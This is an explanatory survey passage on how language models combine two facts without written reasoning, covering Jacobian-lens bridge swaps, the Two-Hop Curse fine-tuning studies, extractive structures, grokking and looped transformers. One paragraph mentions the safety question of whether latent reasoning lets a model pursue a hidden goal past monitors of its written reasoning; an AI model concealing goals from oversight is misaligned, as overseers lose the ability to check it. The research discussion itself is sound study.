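The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to the features for saying "Austin", bypassing Texas. The model was using both this shortcut and a two-step inference in the same forward pass. Recall and inference can therefore both contribute to a correct answer. The swap shows that the route through Texas can outweigh the direct one when researchers manipulate it, but it does not measure how much each route contributed to the ordinary answer.

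The experiment also doesn't show how Claude usually answers questions about state capitals, let alone two-hop questions in general. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published examples as a biased sample. The two-step route might be unusually clear in the prompts where they could trace it.

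Such studies are small because the analysis takes so much labour. A LessWrong post on automated circuit interpretation cites an estimate of about two hours for an experienced person to analyse one prompt. The related paper, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), tested how well the features in such graphs carried over when the entities changed, for example from Dallas to Oakland. It found that 64% of the early-layer features carried over, while features in later layers were more specific to the word the model was about to produce. Two questions with the same structure may therefore share only part of a circuit.

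### Swapping the bridge in larger models

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers tried a similar swap on a larger set of questions and on newer models. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the final hidden states at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix *J* that translates from that layer's format into the final one:

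lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)).

The logit lens is the special case in which *J* changes nothing. With the translation, the researchers could read concepts in earlier layers and replace one concept with another without changing the rest of the hidden state.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the unstated intermediate concept with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

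The model seems to have used the bridge before it worked out the answer. The researchers also tried swapping the answers directly, and found that swapping the bridge took effect about 17% earlier in the network. This is evidence against the possibility that the representation of "spider" already includes the number 8, in which case swapping the bridge would only replace one answer with another.

These experiments are much better evidence of a general tendency than a single graph could be. Still, the models answered nearly all of these short questions correctly to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones. The failed swaps are also ambiguous, because the model might have taken a shortcut or the lens might have captured its representation of the bridge poorly. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts whose names are single tokens, which leaves out many people and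 places.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens concepts at each position, except for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests barely declined. Translation and trivia answers also got worse, so the damage extended beyond combining facts. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Writing a step down appears to reduce the need to hold it in a hidden state.

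The Jacobian lens also showed Opus 4.5 carrying out a longer computation in order. When the model was asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the leading number was 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. The contrast with the four-hop questions of Liu and colleagues may come from the task, because a model can predict a plausible country from the wording of a question but has little basis for predicting 49 before it has calculated 42.

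Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied hidden computation in two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One problem was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 + 6. They placed a row of meaningless tokens, such as dots, between the question and the answer, which gave the models more positions to compute in but no written steps. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens showed the first atomic number mainly at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.

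Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the model used what it computed there. They took simpler questions that add a given number to one fact, such as Mozart's age at death, and copied the model's stored internal values at 100 dots from one question to another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of answers to the second, and in 13% of cases the model gave it as its answer.

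In the tungsten type of question, which asks for the sum of two atomic numbers, the model can look up each number independently, whereas it has to identify Lennon before it can look up his spouse. When the model answered the tungsten type of question wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable inside it but their sum was missing, so it had retrieved both facts and failed to combine them.

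## Why facts taught in separate documents often fail to combine

Models are especially bad at combining two facts that are both new to them and come from separate documents. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, reported that none of the models they trained could combine two such facts without writing out the steps, and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation of language models. By 2025 they had found an exception and retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The original failure still needs explaining, and the exception makes that harder.

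### Russ, Hay and Showing

Each of the 693 invented chains links a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birthplace, like the one from Russ through Hay to Showing. The training data included two-hop questions for 450 of these chains. Balesni and colleagues wrote each two-hop question in two versions, one whose answer names the spouse before the city and one whose answer gives only the city. With 30 wordings of each question, the training data contained 41,580 one-hop examples and 27,000 two-hop examples.

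These 450 worked chains were meant to teach the model to combine facts, but it can also answer them by memorizing 450 cities, which teaches it nothing that helps with the 243 held-out chains.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they performed at chance, even though each test prompt included 20 solved examples and the researchers restricted Llama and Qwen to the cities that were possible answers. Throughout training, those two models gave the correct city no higher probability than a city from someone else's question.

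Llama's immediate answers stayed at chance whether it trained on all the examples, on the single facts plus two-hop answers without written steps, or on the single facts alone. Leaving out the examples with written steps did make Llama worse at questions where it wrote out its steps.

GPT-4o's failure is weaker evidence than it seems that a stronger model would not have solved the problem. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini even when the models wrote out their reasoning steps. Balesni and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o learned the new facts less well because of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which outsiders have to use for these models.

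### Two attempts at a repair

One possible cause, which Biran and colleagues suggested for real facts, is that the layers holding the second fact have already run by the time the model finds the bridge. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because the actual accuracy was zero. If facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts more than once.

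They tested the idea anyway by forcing the model to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces. They trained Llama 3 8B on the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally on the worked two-hop questions while updating all layers. They ran this cycle twice so that later stages would not erase what earlier ones had taught. The loss on the right answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance, and the model still could not answer the questions.

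This rules out bad ordering as the only obstacle. Ordering may still matter, because a fact can be in a suitable layer but in a form that the model can't use there. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps, even when all layers were free to change throughout.

The other repair was aimed at the bridge entity. Ordinary training rewards only the right output, so "Showing" earns the same reward whether the model memorized it or worked it out through Hay. The researchers therefore added a second target, which applied at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". There, the hidden state after layer 10 of 32 was supposed to represent Hay:

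total loss = next-token loss + *c* × bridge loss,

where *c* sets how much the bridge counts. In one version, the bridge loss was low if the logit lens gave a high probability to the token "Hay". In the other, it was low if the hidden state resembled the embedding of "Hay", which is the vector the network starts from when that word appears in its input.

Neither version helped. On the worked chains, the bridge loss fell to zero, so the model had learned to represent the spouse at layer 10. On the held-out chains, it stayed near chance, so the model had learned the 450 bridges it was trained on without learning to find bridges in general.

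The experiment was meant to test whether a model that clearly represented Hay in a middle layer could then find Showing. Training never produced such a model for the held-out questions, so the failure doesn't settle whether it could. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that their extra target rewarded the model for representing the bridge but not for using it to look anything up.

### When the facts did combine

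Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions immediately if both facts had been in the same training document. A typical document read "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." The facts always came in that order because of the reversal curse. But when both facts share a document, the model could learn to link Russ directly to Showing, a shortcut that separate documents were meant to prevent.

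Balesni and colleagues then put other material between the two facts. A few sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance, although the loss was still slightly lower for the right city.

In the comments on a post by Balesni and colleagues, a reader objected that a model could beat chance here just by naming any city from the right document. One of the researchers sympathized with the view that the same-document result probably doesn't count as true reasoning, and wished they had compared the model with that baseline. The reader later repeated the experiment with three other couples in each document and got about 25% accuracy in one run, against about 5% in the paper. The reader took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning. But a document with four couples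 contains four cities, so a model that always recalled the right document and then guessed would also score 25%.

Llama also answered some questions immediately when both facts were in the prompt, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. It had not been trained on any of these couples. This is latent reasoning but not out-of-context reasoning, since the premises are in the prompt. The model can attend to both sentences and doesn't have to retrieve anything about the couple from its weights.

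The important exception is experiments that join an invented fact to a real one, as with the fictional person who likes Scala. Similarly, if a model learns in fine-tuning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, it may correctly name Guido van Rossum when asked who created Kevin's favourite language.

The researchers created 17 sets of about 20 facts, each linking fictional people to real things such as programming languages or countries, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each set. The copies answered more than 99% of questions about the invented facts correctly and about 65% of questions about the real ones. They scored only about 20% on the two-hop questions, partly because they didn't know some of the real facts. Even a model that combined facts perfectly could hardly have scored much above 65%, so by this rough measure the copies combined the facts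 in nearly a third of the cases where they knew both.

The models that succeeded had much less help than those that failed. Their training data contained no worked two-hop questions and only one wording of each fact, although they were trained on the facts 20 times. Balesni and colleagues report that differences in learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), number of passes and use of paraphrases do not explain the contrast.

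Results also vary widely around the 20% average depending on the category of question, possibly because models hold some facts in a more usable form than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can recite but not build on. The best predictor of whether facts were active, ahead of the model's ability to recall them, was whether a simple linear calculation could read them from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. That study tested statistical generalizations rather than two-hop questions, so the parallel is only suggestive.

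### Why the title changed

The 2024 paper defined the two-hop curse as a complete failure to combine separately learned facts without written reasoning. Llama learned about Kevin and Python separately but combined the two facts often enough to rule out such a general failure.

Balesni and colleagues originally supported their claim with real facts too. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and reported that when the models didn't write out their steps, they got every question wrong in more than half of the categories. They suggested that the successes in the other categories might come from documents that contained both facts. That may be true of many real questions, but it can't be true of the one about Kevin.

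In the original version, Balesni and colleagues also drew a hopeful conclusion for AI safety, that a model unable to reason silently would find it harder to pursue a hidden goal. In the current version, they warn against this inference. They now conclude that language models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning", and that how this ability changes with model size remains unclear. They also warn other researchers against both false successes and false failures.

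The researchers advise against using trivia questions as a stand-in for the reasoning that matters. To test whether monitoring a model's written reasoning would catch misbehaviour, they recommend giving agents harmful tasks and having another model monitor what the agents write. In the discussion of their post, another researcher said that basic findings about how models differ from people are still worth looking for. One of the paper's researchers agreed, and said the team might have "over-updated a bit" after failing to find the clean result it had expected.

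### The bridge as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the two facts fail to combine because the bridge between them is an output in one and an input in the other. When a model trains on "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to produce a hidden state that makes "Hay" the next token. When it trains on "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to produce "Showing" after reading "Hay". To answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?" without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to use the result of the first lookup as the starting point of the second. But the hidden state that leads it to output "Hay" may be very different from the one it forms when it reads "Hay".

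This fits the fully invented chains well. When a model writes out the steps, its answer to the first becomes part of its input, so the second lookup can start as it did in training. If both facts are in one training document, the model can learn to link Russ to Showing directly. If both are in the prompt, it doesn't need the stored facts.

It also agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that upper layers learn from single facts only how to output an answer. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* estimates how much information a model has to store and concludes that a model seems to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but not to answer them with written steps. One would expect this if a fact stored for one role is not available for the other.

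Kevin's case doesn't fit this explanation. Here too, Llama learned "Python" as an output, when it trained on Kevin's favourite language, and then needed it as an input to find van Rossum. If the mismatch always stopped models from combining facts, Llama should have failed. Balesni and colleagues say they can't explain why it succeeded. Supposing that models store fine-tuned facts differently from pretrained ones doesn't help either, because Llama combined one of each.

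A reader of the post proposed that the difference comes from the bridge entity. Python appeared countless times in pretraining, so the model has probably formed a single concept of it that many facts share. Hay appears in only two facts, and the model may never have formed a concept of it. One of the researchers found this plausible. The reader later reported small experiments with sets of six associated items, such as a country, a colour and an animal. After training on 12 of the 30 possible directed pairs, a model with 70 million weights could fill in pairs it had not been trained on. A larger model failed, though the reader trained it by a different method. These informal results suggest that training on an entity in more combinations can help a model use it in new ones.

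### Extractive structures

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) give a fuller account in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, whose experiments inspired the test with Kevin. They treat fine-tuning as a communication problem. Training encodes a fact in the weights without any indication of how it will be used later, and the forward pass has to decode it in a way that suits the question.

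In Feng and colleagues' main example, a model is trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. They divide the parts of the network used to answer into three groups. Informative components store the new link from John Doe to Tokyo as changes in their weights. Upstream components process the question so that it activates this link, and downstream components turn Tokyo into "Japanese". The upstream and downstream components are the extractive structures, and the model must already have them when fine-tuning begins.

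To locate these components, the researchers compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Let *R* be the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the right answer, and let *W* and *W*′ be the weights of one component before and after. The component's informative score is

*I* = *R*(with *W* replaced by *W*′) − *R*,

which is the improvement from updating that component alone. The downstream score measures the improvement when a component keeps its old weights but receives the input that the updated earlier layers would send it. The upstream score measures how much more the answer depends on a component once the later layers have their new weights. Calculating all this exactly would take too many runs, so Feng and colleagues used approximations.

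They fine-tuned OLMo 7B, an open model, on facts about 20 invented people. In one set, the new fact comes first and provides the bridge, as in John Doe's case. In the other, it comes second, so the model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and must then name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The model learned to answer both kinds of question, so a new fact can take either place in the chain when the other fact comes from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues tested only the first arrangement.

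The scores indicated that the two kinds of question use different copies of a fact. When the new fact came first, the important changes were in early and middle layers, at the person's name. When it came second, they were in late layers, at the last word of the question. To check this, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so that those layers could not change. They then ranked the right answer among the 20 possible ones, where 0 is the top of the list and guessing would average 9.5:

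| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

With either group of layers frozen, the model still recalled the single facts perfectly, with an average rank of 0.00. A model can therefore recite a fact and use it in one position in a chain, yet hardly be able to use it in the other. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* likewise finds that models retrieve fine-tuned facts by two routes, one at the name of the entity and one at the last word before the answer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) applies this idea by writing the same fact into many layers, from the 5th to the 20th, so that a copy is available wherever a question needs it.

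One of the failed repairs may have put the birthplaces too early in the model. Balesni and colleagues forced them into layers 12 to 24 of a 32-layer Llama model. In OLMo, which also has 32 layers, facts confined to the first 24 layers were nearly useless as the second step. Llama may differ from OLMo, though, and bad placement can't explain why the models also failed when training could change every layer.

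### How a model gets its extractive structures

Feng and colleagues propose that these structures develop during pretraining, when a model trains on a consequence of a fact already stored in its weights. Suppose the weights store the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the next document implies that people in his city speak Japanese. The model can memorize this as a separate fact, or it can learn to get from the stored "Tokyo" to "Japanese". If it trains on the consequence first, it has no stored fact to build on and can only memorize the consequence.

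This predicts that the order of the training data should matter, even when the content is the same. To test this, the researchers assigned an animal to each of 20 cities and made up two verbs, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained three copies of the model on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, one with the facts first, one with the implications first, and one with the two mixed together. They then taught each copy only the "dax" facts for 20 new people and tested whether it could work out their animals.

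All three copies had learned the original sentences. The copies that had seen the facts first, or mixed in with the implications, were much better at working out the new people's animals than the copy that had seen the implications first. That copy did improve a little, so some other mechanism must also contribute, but Feng and colleagues have not identified it.

They also tried to transplant the skill. They took a model that had learned the facts, trained it on the implications, and recorded how its weights changed in that second stage. They added this change to another copy that had learned different cities for the same people:

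grafted weights = weights after the different facts + (weights after the original facts and implications − weights after the original facts).

In the second copy, the average rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A graft from a model trained on the implications alone improved it only to 8.38. The change in weights must therefore have included a usable way to get from cities to animals, because a change containing only memorized animals should have made the second copy produce the original ones. The change did include some memorization, since the original animals also moved up the ranking, to 3.30.

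This account explains the Kevin result better than the mismatch between output and input does. Llama already had a route from Python to its creator, so fine-tuning only had to connect Kevin to Python in a way that the route could use. The temple question is similar, because pretraining had already provided the route from the temple to Tokyo. Pretraining provided no such route for either part of Russ's chain, because it never trained the model to look up anything about Hay.

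It is less clear why the 450 worked chains did not fill this gap. The model learned them alongside the facts they followed from, much as in the mixed order that worked for OLMo. The difference may be how often the bridges recurred. The new people in the animal experiment were linked to the same 20 cities as the original 80 people, so the model had already practised going from each city to its animal with several people. In the invented families, each spouse belonged to only one chain, so the model never practised using a held-out spouse's birthplace as a second step. If so, models learn to use particular facts in particular positions, not how to combine facts in general. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, in small models trained from scratch, accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at chance for people who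 had never appeared in a combination.

The bridge in Russ's chain is unfamiliar and the second fact is new, while neither is true of Kevin's, so we can't tell from comparing the two chains which difference matters more. A useful further test would be to teach a model two new facts about a familiar bridge, for example that John Doe lives in Tokyo and that Tokyo has a new mayor.

Feng and colleagues found that a model's ability to draw implications from the facts it learns depends heavily on training settings. At one learning rate, OLMo learned the facts and could draw their implications. At a rate about three times higher, it learned the facts just as well but was much worse at doing so. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models showed the same effects more weakly and were even more sensitive to the settings. A single failed fine-tuning experiment is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot combine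 facts.

### Changing the bridge directly

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) tested the idea of a mismatch between output and input much more directly. Shi changed facts that models already knew about people and things, for instance by teaching a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The model then had to name the head of state of that person's country. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights learned almost all the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of 213 such questions. With the original facts, they had answered 51 to 54% of the same questions correctly. Many of their wrong answers were the bridge itself, such as "Japan" for the head of state.

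Shi compared the hidden state at the end of phrases like "the country of citizenship of [person's name]" with the one that the original model forms when it reads "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning did not bring the two closer together in the layers where the second lookup takes place. The model had learned to output "Japan", but its second lookup still started from a different state, which in most cases was closer to the person's old country than to the new one.

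Replacing that hidden state with the one for Japan restored much of the lost accuracy. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose to about 55%, from between 21 and 28% depending on how Shi had taught the fact. Inserting the hidden state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup evidently works when it gets the right input, but fine-tuning fails to supply that input.

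Shi then built this into the training. An extra loss term pulls the hidden state *h* for the description towards *e*, the state the original model forms on reading the name of the new country:

reading loss = ‖*h* − *e*‖² ÷ ‖*e*‖².

Another term keeps the hidden states for other people's countries in place. Without any two-hop examples, the three models answered 62 to 71% of the questions, more than they had with their original knowledge. The improvement also appeared on the kind of test that Balesni and colleagues used for Kevin, and in a model with 14 billion weights, still small by 2026 standards.

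Shi's work suggests another reason why the attempt to train the bridge failed. Shi tested both versions of that method on the same questions, and neither did better than ordinary fine-tuning, with accuracies between 15 and 30%. One version trains the hidden state to resemble a word the model is about to output, and the other trains it to resemble a word that has just entered the network, before any layer has processed it. Neither target matches the hidden state of a model that has processed the word and can look up facts about it.

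In these experiments, each new fact had to replace an old one, which may make combining facts harder than it was with Kevin, who had no previous favourite language. More importantly, every bridge was something the model already knew well. Shi's results make the mismatch between output and input a convincing explanation of why models so often fail to use a new fact about a familiar entity. They don't show whether the same training would let a model get from Russ to Showing when all it has read about Hay is a marriage and a birthplace.

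## What models trained from scratch show about learning to combine facts

When a fine-tuned model fails to combine two facts, its pretraining may be part of the cause, but nobody can list every fact and combination in the pretraining data. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on facts about invented worlds. Because they generate the entire training set, they know which facts it contains, which of them it combines, and which questions a model can answer only by inference.

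Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave each entity 20 relations, each leading to a random entity, for a total of 40,000 single facts. Each entity and relation was one meaningless token. With names in place of the tokens, a fact might read "Alice, son, Bob". A two-hop question might read "Alice, son, wife", which the model has to complete with Bob's wife, say Carol. Since the links are random, the model can't get the answer from the wording or by guessing what is typical.

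Wang and colleagues trained the model on all 40,000 facts and on many two-hop questions with their answers. These questions used 95% of the facts (the combined facts). The other 5% (the isolated facts) appeared only on their own. The researchers then tested the model on new questions, some joining two combined facts and others joining two isolated ones.

### Learning long after memorizing

After about 14,000 training steps, the model got more than 99% of the answers in its training data right. Until then, it had never correctly answered more than 9.2% of the new questions that required combining facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it on the same data, and after roughly 50 times as many steps it could answer almost all of them. Researchers use the term grokking for cases where a model memorizes its training data early and generalizes only much later.

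When the model had just finished memorizing, the logit lens already showed the bridge entity, Bob, in the middle layers. But changing the hidden state there had very little effect on the answer, so the model was probably matching the whole question directly to a memorized name. That effect grew much stronger during the long second phase, as the upper layers learned to get from Bob to Carol.

How soon this happened depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts in the training data:

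ratio = (two-hop questions in training) ÷ (combined facts).

The model went through the long delay described above when the ratio was 7.2, but at a ratio of 18 it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished memorizing the training questions. Adding more entities at a constant ratio made no such difference. Larger models needed fewer training steps but ended up with the same abilities and failures.

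The ratio matters because it affects how much a model must store if it memorizes the answers, as a rough count shows. There are 38,000 combined facts, so a ratio of 7.2 gives 273,600 two-hop questions. A model that memorizes everything has to store those answers and the 40,000 single facts, or 313,600 items. A model that works in two steps needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. At a ratio of 18, the memorizing model has to store 724,000 items, while the two-step model still needs at most 80,000. Training usually includes weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and so favours the solution that stores less. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the weight decay, grokking came sooner.

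By this measure, Balesni and colleagues' examples about fictional families did little to push a model toward learning the two-step method, because the worked chains supplied only one two-hop question for every two facts.

### Facts that have never come second

The model got every question that joined two isolated facts wrong, even after 2 million training steps. This result doesn't show which fact was the obstacle. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the two positions separately in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* and found three stages of learning. Their model first memorized the training data, then learned to answer new questions about combined facts, and finally learned to use an isolated fact as the first step, as long as the second step was a combined fact. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second step.

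Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested all four arrangements. The last column of the table gives their results for a looped transformer, which runs its layers twice:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | Near-perfect | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Combined | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
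| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

Ye and colleagues also ran a stricter test. From the facts that training questions combined, they chose some and removed every question in which those facts came second, while keeping questions in which they came first. The model then failed on new questions that needed the chosen facts as the second step, but its accuracy on other questions did not drop. The more often a fact came second in training, the sooner the model learned to use it as the second step.

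The first position is easier because a single fact and a two-hop question can begin in the same way. After the model reads "Alice, son", its hidden state is exactly the same in both cases because it depends only on the text so far. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first half of the two-hop question, but nothing comparable trains the second half. Ye and colleagues regard the success with isolated first facts as a by-product of this overlap. It appeared when 80% of the facts were combined, but not when 50% or 30% were.

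These experiments are also a reason for caution about the logit lens. In the memorizing stage, Ye and colleagues could already read the right bridge from 92% of the hidden states that came from combined facts, yet the model could not answer new questions. Accuracy rose only as the hidden states for one entity became more alike, so that later layers received much the same hidden state for Bob whether the question identified him as Alice's son or as someone else's brother. Zhang and colleagues checked this by replacing the hidden state for Bob in one question with the hidden state from another fact about Bob. The swap usually ruined the answer early in training but usually did not later, and this change came at about the same time as the improvement on new questions.

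Consistent hidden states are not enough if, as Zhang and colleagues argue, single facts teach the upper layers only to output an entity. To test this, they tried to use a linear map, which multiplies every hidden state by the same matrix, to predict the last layer's hidden state from layer 5's. For single facts, the prediction was almost perfect on new examples, so the upper layers did little more than convert one format into another. The prediction was much worse for two-hop questions, because at layer 5 the model still had to combine "Bob" and "wife".

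If pretrained models work the same way, they should combine facts well mainly where their training text has already used the second fact as the end of a chain. This would fit the case of Kevin and Python, since plenty of text probably links some person or project to Python and then to its creator. It might also help explain why the models tested on SOCRATES did so much better with countries as bridges than with years. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Ye and colleagues call their findings preliminary guidance, because language models have far richer knowledge than a model of an invented world.

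### Storing each fact twice

If an ordinary transformer identifies Bob only after the layers that store "Bob, wife, Carol" have run, it needs another copy of that fact in a later layer. Wang and colleagues point out that training encourages this later copy only if the fact comes second in some training question, since the earlier copy is otherwise enough.

A different task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a model on people's ages and on comparisons such as which of two people is younger. The model can look up both ages at once in the same lower layers and compare them in higher layers, so it needs only one copy of each age. It again learned through grokking, but this time it could also use isolated facts.

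In a harder version of this task, the training data left out some people's ages and only compared them with other people's. The model had to compare the ages of two such people, which meant finding intermediaries among thousands of facts. It got 99.3% right. Wang and colleagues found that it had inferred most of the missing ages, although no training example stated them and the model was never trained to produce them. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2024, received the relevant facts in their prompts and scored at most 37.3%. Guessing would score 33.3%.

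*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* tests the idea of two copies by measuring how much information models store. Identifying one person among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. If each person has *R* relations to other people, a model could answer all the two-hop questions in three ways:

- memorizing every two-hop answer takes *N* × *R*² × log₂ *N* bits;
- storing each fact twice takes 2 × *N* × *R* × log₂ *N* bits;
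- storing each fact once and reusing it takes *N* × *R* × log₂ *N* bits.

For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, these come to about 2.9 million, 340,000 and 170,000 bits. Earlier research found that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits per weight. Training models of many sizes and measuring how well they answer can therefore show which of the three estimates matches that capacity.

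The study trained models with between 250,000 and 15 million weights on up to 250,000 fictional people. When the models answered immediately, the results fitted two copies far better than either alternative, but when they wrote out the intermediate step, the results fitted one copy.

The evidence is indirect because it depends on the figure of 2 bits per weight, and the study's own models stored only about 1.6 bits per weight when they learned single facts. The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the bridge entity from the hidden states, but the probes did not find it. Even so, the models failed on the questions we would expect them to fail if they needed separate copies for the two positions.

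### What formal limits imply

Theorists have proved limits on what transformers can compute without a chain of thought. These limits exist because a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the problem is. A model that writes out its steps can take as many as it needs, and *Examining Two Hop Reasoning* notes that the limits don't apply to it.

A model can still answer two-hop questions immediately despite these limits. Two lookups fit easily into a network with dozens of layers, and the models of Wang and colleagues did them with eight. The limits matter more for long chains, where a model may run out of layers. Storing facts separately for each position also takes more space as chains grow, because a fact that can come third needs another copy. A real model might avoid part of this problem by memorizing common combinations or looking up several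 facts at once.

A proof that a transformer could perform a task does not guarantee that training will teach it to. An eight-layer model has enough room to store every isolated fact twice, but in these experiments it never did so. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) likewise argues that whether a model can learn a solution matters far more than whether one exists.

### Running the same layers twice

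A looped transformer can reuse a single copy of each fact. It starts, like any transformer, from the embeddings of the words in the question. If *H*₀ stands for these embeddings and *f* for the whole stack of layers, then

*H*₁ = *f*(*H*₀) and *H*₂ = *f*(*H*₁),

and the model reads its answer from *H*₂. For the question "Alice, son, wife", the first pass should find Bob and leave a representation of him at the word "son". In the second pass, the same layers start from this representation and the word "wife". They include the layers that store "Bob, wife, Carol", so the model can now reach that fact without a second copy.

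Wang and colleagues tried a version of this by making the upper four layers of their model identical to the lower four. The model then learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than combined ones. Zhang and colleagues used the same arrangement and got the scores in the last column of the table. A looped model with a more modern, Llama-style design scored only 54% on pairs of isolated facts. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the two designs scored 66% and 62%.

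In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They created two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and the same 50 relations. The model trained on the single facts of both worlds but on two-hop questions about only the first, so no entity from the second world served as a bridge in training. Zhang and colleagues had used the same entities in isolated and combined facts, and 7.2 training questions per combined fact instead of two. A plain looped transformer answered 71.1% of new questions about the first world but only 8.3% about the second.

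The model had found the bridge by the end of the first pass, when the logit lens gave the right entity a probability of almost 100% in both worlds. But the hidden state for Bob was quite unlike Bob's embedding, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. When the model trains on "Bob, wife, Carol", its first layer receives Bob's embedding. In the second pass of a two-hop question, the same layer receives a hidden state that it has had little training on.

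Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without training the model any further. Between the two passes, they blended the hidden state with the embedding of the most probable entity:

new state = (1 − *α*) × hidden state + *α* × embedding.

With *α* at 0.1, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With *α* around 0.5, it approached 100%.

This is similar to the mismatch between output and input that Shi found in pretrained models. Shi saw no benefit from training a hidden state to resemble an embedding, but that state was in the middle of the network. A looped transformer feeds the hidden state back to the first layer, which normally receives embeddings.

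The paper's model, DiscoLoop, builds this correction into the network. After the first pass, it turns the hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token, averages all token embeddings weighted by those probabilities, and adds the result to the hidden state. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on both worlds. When the facts were written as simple English sentences, accuracy on the second world was about 95%. The benefit in ordinary pretraining was small. Among models with 440 million weights, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain looped model.

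### The disagreement over DiscoLoop

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, could not reproduce the main result. They trained DiscoLoop 32 times on the same kind of two-world data, with various settings, but its accuracy on the second world never rose above 2%.

Zhang and Chen traced the failure to the position where the model gives its answer. In their runs, the first pass memorized the answers to the training questions. DiscoLoop then added the embedding of each memorized answer at that position, and the second pass copied it, so the model could do well on its training data without using the bridge. When Zhang and Chen inserted a wrong entity at the answer position between the two passes, the model gave that entity as its answer to 99% of the training questions and all the test questions.

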